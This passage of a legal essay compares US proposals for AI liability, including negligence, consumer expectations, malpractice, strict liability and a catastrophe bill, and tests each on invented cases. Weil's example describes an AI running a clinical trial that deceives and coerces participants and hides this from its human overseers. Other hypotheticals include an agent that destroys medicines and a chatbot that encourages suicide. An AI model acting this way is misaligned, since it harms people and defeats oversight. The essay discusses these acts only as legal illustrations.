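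## Proposals to replace or supplement the requirement

European claimants can win without naming a safer design, and several American scholars want claims over AI models to work the same way. They disagree about what the claimant should have to prove instead. Ramakrishnan would have courts consider mostly whether the developer was careless, while Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would have them consider what consumers expected. Bryan Choi would eventually have courts compare some developers with their peers, as they do with doctors. Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they were careful.

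### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way can take her negligence claim to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. She also has to prove that the model's behaviour caused her injury. The jury may find for her but does not have to, and the developer can try to show that it took reasonable care. The idea comes from the malfunction doctrine in product liability.

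The proposal also builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, the similar rule in negligence. An older version of that rule requires the claimant to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever injured her. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is of little use for AI, because control does not separate careless developers from careful ones. He prefers a newer version, which applies to accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. His definitions of a malfunction would help judges decide which kinds of model behaviour qualify.

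Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care. Negligence law protects people mainly against physical harm, and only in narrow circumstances against purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that swindles a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He cites a 2023 New York decision that allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. He argues that a developer is even more closely connected to its agent's fraud, because it made the agent.

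Weil doubts that negligence law can deal with a danger that nobody knows how to remove. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If he is right, a court could not identify a missing precaution, and negligence would have the same gap as section 2(b).

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, one judge said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have prevented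 its model's behaviour, an argument he thinks would invite punitive damages. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

He is right that a release can be negligent, but his precedents are less helpful for a general-purpose model, because millions of people benefit from using one and it is hard to call it too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also favours negligence partly because it takes those benefits into account. The more useful a model is, the more easily its developer can justify releasing it with a danger that nobody can fix. If that justification succeeds, the injured person gets nothing. His rule would bring more of these claims before a jury than section 2(b) does, but many could still fail.

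### Consumer expectations and the "perfection tax"

Geistfeld would return to section 402A's consumer expectations test. Claimants would not have to propose a better design or prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the product's failure to meet consumer expectations caused their injuries. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he had already defended the view that liability for designs is strict, which most state courts officially hold. The Third Restatement treats the courts' talk of strict liability as a cover for negligence, while Geistfeld thinks courts have been enforcing a kind of warranty all along.

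In July 2026 he added an argument about AI safety measures. He reads the Third Restatement as treating a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the intended design. That definition works for an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it inflates under those conditions and a passenger is still hurt, it has not departed from the intended design.

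AI developers often state the purpose of a safety measure as an outcome, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful reply would then depart from what the developer intended and count as a malfunction, making the developer strictly liable even if nobody could have built a better safety measure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding measures that reduce harm.

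Suppose a developer adds a filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous replies. If the developer intended to stop them all, it is strictly liable for the hundredth, even though its users are much safer than before. Under Geistfeld's test, the result depends on what users had reason to expect. If the developer had clearly warned them that the filter misses about one dangerous reply in 100, a single miss would not show a defect. If the filter missed ten in 100, it would be more dangerous than users expected, and someone injured by one of those replies could win.

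The tax would be heavy only if courts took the developer's stated goal literally, and a developer might avoid it by promising to reduce harmful replies instead of preventing them. One of Ramakrishnan's definitions of a malfunction also refers to the developer's intentions, but his rule would impose a smaller tax because a careful developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

The role of warnings is more worrying, because a company could warn users that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm and then argue that a suicidal teenager should have expected it to do so. Geistfeld may avoid this result, since he refers to adequate warnings of *inherent* dangers. But a court would probably have to consider whether the developer could have removed a danger to decide whether it is inherent, so the parties would again be arguing about alternative designs.

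His test also works poorly for bystanders, who have no expectations of a product they never used. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected an injured person's claim against a manufacturer whose fertiliser someone had turned into a weapon, because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, a hospital would lose its claim over a cyberattack if the model worked as its paying users expected. Warnings on users' screens would not have helped the hospital either.

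Users and bystanders can also want opposite things. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training an image model to refuse pornographic requests. This would protect people whose likenesses users might exploit, but it would frustrate users who wanted lawful images. The law could instead consider the safety that everyone affected may legitimately expect, as European law arguably does. Ramakrishnan thinks this change would be easier than others to product liability, but he is not sure American courts or legislatures want to make it.

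### Professional malpractice

When a patient sues a doctor, jurors judge the doctor by the customs of the profession, not by their own view of reasonable care. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether courts should treat AI developers the same way.

He thinks this standard suits an occupation that meets three conditions:

- Its members have to rely on subjective judgement, because the field is an inexact art.
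- Those judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
- The occupation fulfils a vital function in society.

Surgery clearly qualifies because surgeons disagree about techniques, patients sometimes die whichever technique a surgeon uses, and people would suffer if fear of lawsuits drove surgeons out of work. Choi argued in earlier work that software developers qualify too.

AI developers fit the conditions less well. They exercise judgement when they choose a learning algorithm, set hyperparameters and prepare data, although some of them reuse other people's choices. Choi accepts that some harm from AI is unavoidable. But in 2024 he did not think society depended on AI as it does on ordinary software, and he expected experts to reach more agreement about deep learning than they have about software in general. He therefore favours strict liability for now. Once AI becomes essential, he would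 use the malpractice standard where experts disagree and ordinary negligence where they agree.

The heart patient's claim could then depend on which of the developer's choices he criticised. If experts agreed that developers should test chatbots in long conversations, he could argue that skipping those tests was ordinary negligence. If they disagreed about how strongly training should discourage flattery, he would have to prove that this developer's choice was outside the range that competent developers accept. He would not have to prove that a better design was feasible, although evidence that most developers used one would help him.

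The malpractice standard would let developers try different methods without a lay jury choosing between them. Its main weakness, common to standards based on industry custom, is that a few leading companies could protect one another by all running the same weak tests. It is also doubtful that developers need the protection. AI has become more important since Choi wrote, but surgeons are protected because there might otherwise be too few of them, and there is little sign of a shortage of chatbot developers.

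Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, suggests a related rule under which a company would be safe from liability if it met best practices set by companies or a standards body. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. Under this rule, a claimant with proof of a cheap, safer design could lose because the best practices did not mention it. Ball's own concern is that the protection would gradually erode, as he thinks earlier limits on liability have.

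Ball also imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that divide the risks between a developer and its business customers. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims. A hospital might get worse terms than a florist, because mistakes in a hospital are more dangerous. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but bystanders would have no say in the terms. Ball does not intend the contracts to cover catastrophes.

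### Strict liability for developers

Strict liability would be simplest for claimants, who would have to prove only that the developer's system caused their injury. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares the dangers of AI with pollution, because in both cases a company can impose risks on other people without paying for them. The usual remedy for greenhouse gases is a tax, since economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. The risk added by an AI release is hard to estimate in advance, but victims can often trace an injury to a particular system afterwards. Weil therefore prefers to make developers pay for harm after it happens.

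His best argument is that strict liability encourages safety research. Under negligence, he says, a developer only has to adopt well-established safety practices, so the law gives it no reason to look for better ones. A developer that must pay for every injury saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent one.

Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from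 that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would receive a hundredth of this, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

The punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples, and they normally require malice or recklessness. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but thinks state courts or legislatures could remove them. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and a small change in their estimate would greatly change the award. At 0.1 per cent, it falls by $1 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and must do so before any system has failed.

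The calculation also assumes that the risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one such deployment in four does, the developer would pay an average of $500 million for taking a $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that punitive damages work badly when such lawsuits are unlikely. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or raise enough money from investors to insure itself, could not deploy the model.

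In October, Weil (2026) returned to the subject in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, urging three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes a narrower version of strict liability. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for legislatures to adopt. The bill would apply if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would cover only general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

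Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even if someone else had modified the model. Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

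The bill would count harm from a single event or over any twelve months, so a chatbot that caused 100 deaths in a year could qualify even if each death happened separately. If it caused 99, the families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill would leave in place, so the threshold is arbitrary from their point of view. The Future of Life Institute wants a special rule for catastrophes because it regards frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or storing explosives. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally imposed strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common, but a legislature could ignore both limits.

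### Objections to strict liability

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) is among the works that oppose strict liability for every AI harm. Its abstract calls the approach a "siren song", tempting because it is hard to look inside a model.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to a completely general rule of strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Other pupils use the same lessons to find jobs or build useful software, and the developer collects only their subscriptions, yet it would owe the victim the stolen money.

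The effect on a model's everyday answers could be worse. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it has a reason to train the model to refuse to answer, even if the answers protect far more people than they endanger.

Weil proposes that governments subsidise the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine, because the developer would receive it whether or not the chatbot answered. He seems right, and a subsidy for answering particular questions would be almost impossible to run. Weil has a better reply where a developer can reduce a risk without losing much usefulness, since strict liability would then mostly encourage the developer to make the model safer. A cheap crisis filter might reduce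 risk in this way, but removing a model's ability to find security flaws would make it much less useful.

The model bill covers only catastrophes, so the examples about programming lessons and medicine don't apply to it. It could still discourage a release that did more good than harm. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers. The developer would pay for any catastrophic attack, with no reduction for those that defenders had stopped.

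Bankruptcy creates a different problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets choosing among three safety programmes for a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, the developer would lose all its assets if the catastrophe happened, but no more than that $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Total for the developer | Expected harm to everyone |
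|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, because $60 million is the smallest total. Under a negligence rule, if juries would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, so it chooses the advanced programme. But if juries would accept only the comprehensive programme, avoiding liability costs $200 million, so the developer chooses the basic one.

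Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can deter a catastrophe better than strict liability, but on these figures only while reasonable care costs less than $60 million. Compulsory insurance might achieve more if an insurer would cover the full $200 billion and charge less for safer programmes, though it is far from certain that any would. Hyperdimensional is sceptical of both liability rules here, because managers tend to ignore disasters of this size instead of spending money to prevent them.

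Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that wider liability would increase the cost of compensating people through insurance. Many scholars want companies that sell AI systems to pay for all injuries and insure against that liability, because it is so hard to prove what went wrong inside such a system. Geistfeld says they overlook how large the increase in cost would be. A health insurer can pay a hospital bill without finding out who was responsible, but a liability insurer may also have to pay lawyers and experts to argue about the cause. Customers would probably bear much of that expense through higher prices.

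This is a good argument against using strict liability mainly to compensate people. It is less effective against Weil, who mainly wants to discourage dangerous releases, because a victim's health insurance gives the developer no reason to make its model safer.

### Keeping a flexible risk-utility test

Courts could also keep the risk-utility test but stop requiring proof of a safer design. Claimants could still present a good alternative as evidence, but those without one could argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, as claimants can in California.

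Sharkey argues more broadly for adapting product liability to AI instead of inventing a new system, as judges have recently adapted it to online shopping. She thinks it is particularly useful while regulators are still working out what rules to write. Her example is fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. When the practice was new, nobody knew how much it endangered groundwater or people's health, and hasty rules could have held back the technology or fixed mistakes in place. Lawsuits let companies try different ways of reducing such dangers, and regulators can later require the best one. Sharkey quotes the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who said that leading AI companies wanted regulation but had no good suggestions for how to regulate them.

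A flexible test suits that kind of uncertainty. If a chatbot lacks an age check, jurors could give that alternative heavy weight because engineers know how to build one. If a model has a tendency that nobody can remove, jurors could consider how often it causes harm and what the developer told users. However, developers could not easily predict what a jury would decide. Claimants would face the same problem they already have in California, where a general-purpose model's total benefits may outweigh almost any injury.

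Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could impose extra damages on a developer, or make its directors personally liable, if the developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used. To obtain either remedy, victims would have to show that the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. They would therefore have a reason to look for safer designs, but could recover ordinary compensation without identifying one.

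### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which wrote section 2(b), announced its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project in 2024. The project will produce Principles instead of a Restatement. Geistfeld explained at the time that there were not yet enough court decisions to restate. He and Ramakrishnan lead the drafting as the project's reporters. Both criticise broad strict liability, but they prefer different replacements for the alternative-design requirement.

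The American Law Institute has decided to concentrate the project on bodily injury and property damage. Defamation, privacy and copyright belong to other projects. A customer's loss from fraud by an AI sales agent would therefore be outside the project's present scope, although the Institute may consider wider harms later.

The Institute's project has not announced a rule on alternative designs. In August 2026 its page listed no adopted text. The page carried articles by both reporters, with a notice that posts do not necessarily represent the Institute's position. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and Geistfeld's consumer expectations test are therefore their own proposals. Finished Principles would not bind a court, but they could be influential, as section 2(b) was in the drafting of the AI LEAD Act.

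### Three cases under each rule

These invented cases show how much the choice of rule matters. In each, the claimant can prove that the model caused the harm.

- **Suicide.** A chatbot encourages a man to kill himself, and he does. His family has good evidence that a cheap crisis filter would have saved him.
- **Cyberattack.** A criminal spends weeks getting round a model's safeguards, then uses it to attack a hospital and ruin some of its equipment. No developer had better safeguards.
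- **Agent.** A warehouse company uses an AI agent to control its refrigeration. The agent switches off the cooling and spoils $5 million of medicines that belong to a drug company. The developer had tested the agent thoroughly, and no known technique would have prevented the accident.

| Rule | Suicide | Cyberattack | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2(b) | The family probably wins because of the filter | The hospital loses | The drug company loses, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable |
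| Flexible risk-utility test | The family probably wins | The hospital probably loses | The drug company loses if the agent's benefits outweigh its risks |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | The family can reach a jury without the filter | The hospital probably loses, because the developer was careful | The drug company may reach a jury, which could find that the developer was careful |
| Consumer expectations | The family probably wins, unless an adequate warning changed what users expect | The hospital probably loses | Uncertain, because the drug company is a bystander |
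| Professional malpractice | The family wins if competent developers normally use such a filter | The hospital loses | The drug company loses if competent developers would have released the agent |
| Weil's strict liability | The family wins | The hospital wins if the attack was foreseeable | The drug company wins |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | No claim, unless the model's total harm in a year reaches a threshold | A claim only if the harm reaches a threshold, such as significant disruption of critical infrastructure | No claim, unless the model's total harm in a year reaches a threshold |

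Ramakrishnan's rule matters most to the family if nobody can build a working filter. In that case, the family's claim fails under section 2(b) unless the judge allows the malfunction inference or finds the design manifestly unreasonable. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the family can still reach a jury because of what the chatbot said, and the developer has to explain why releasing the chatbot was reasonable.

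The hospital has a good chance of winning only under strict liability. That result is harder to defend than the family's, because the developer did all it could to stop the criminal, short of withholding a useful model. Weil would answer that the developer chose to release the model and should count the cost of such attacks in making that choice.

The agent case is the most difficult. The drug company never chose to use the agent and had no control over it, while the developer and the warehouse company both expected to profit from it. The drug company might sue the warehouse company, but that company may have been careful too. If the agent rarely fails and saves warehouses a lot of money, a jury could reasonably decide that releasing it was not negligent, and the drug company or its insurer would then bear the $5 million loss. Under Weil's rule, the developer would pay and could recover the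 money by charging every warehouse slightly more.
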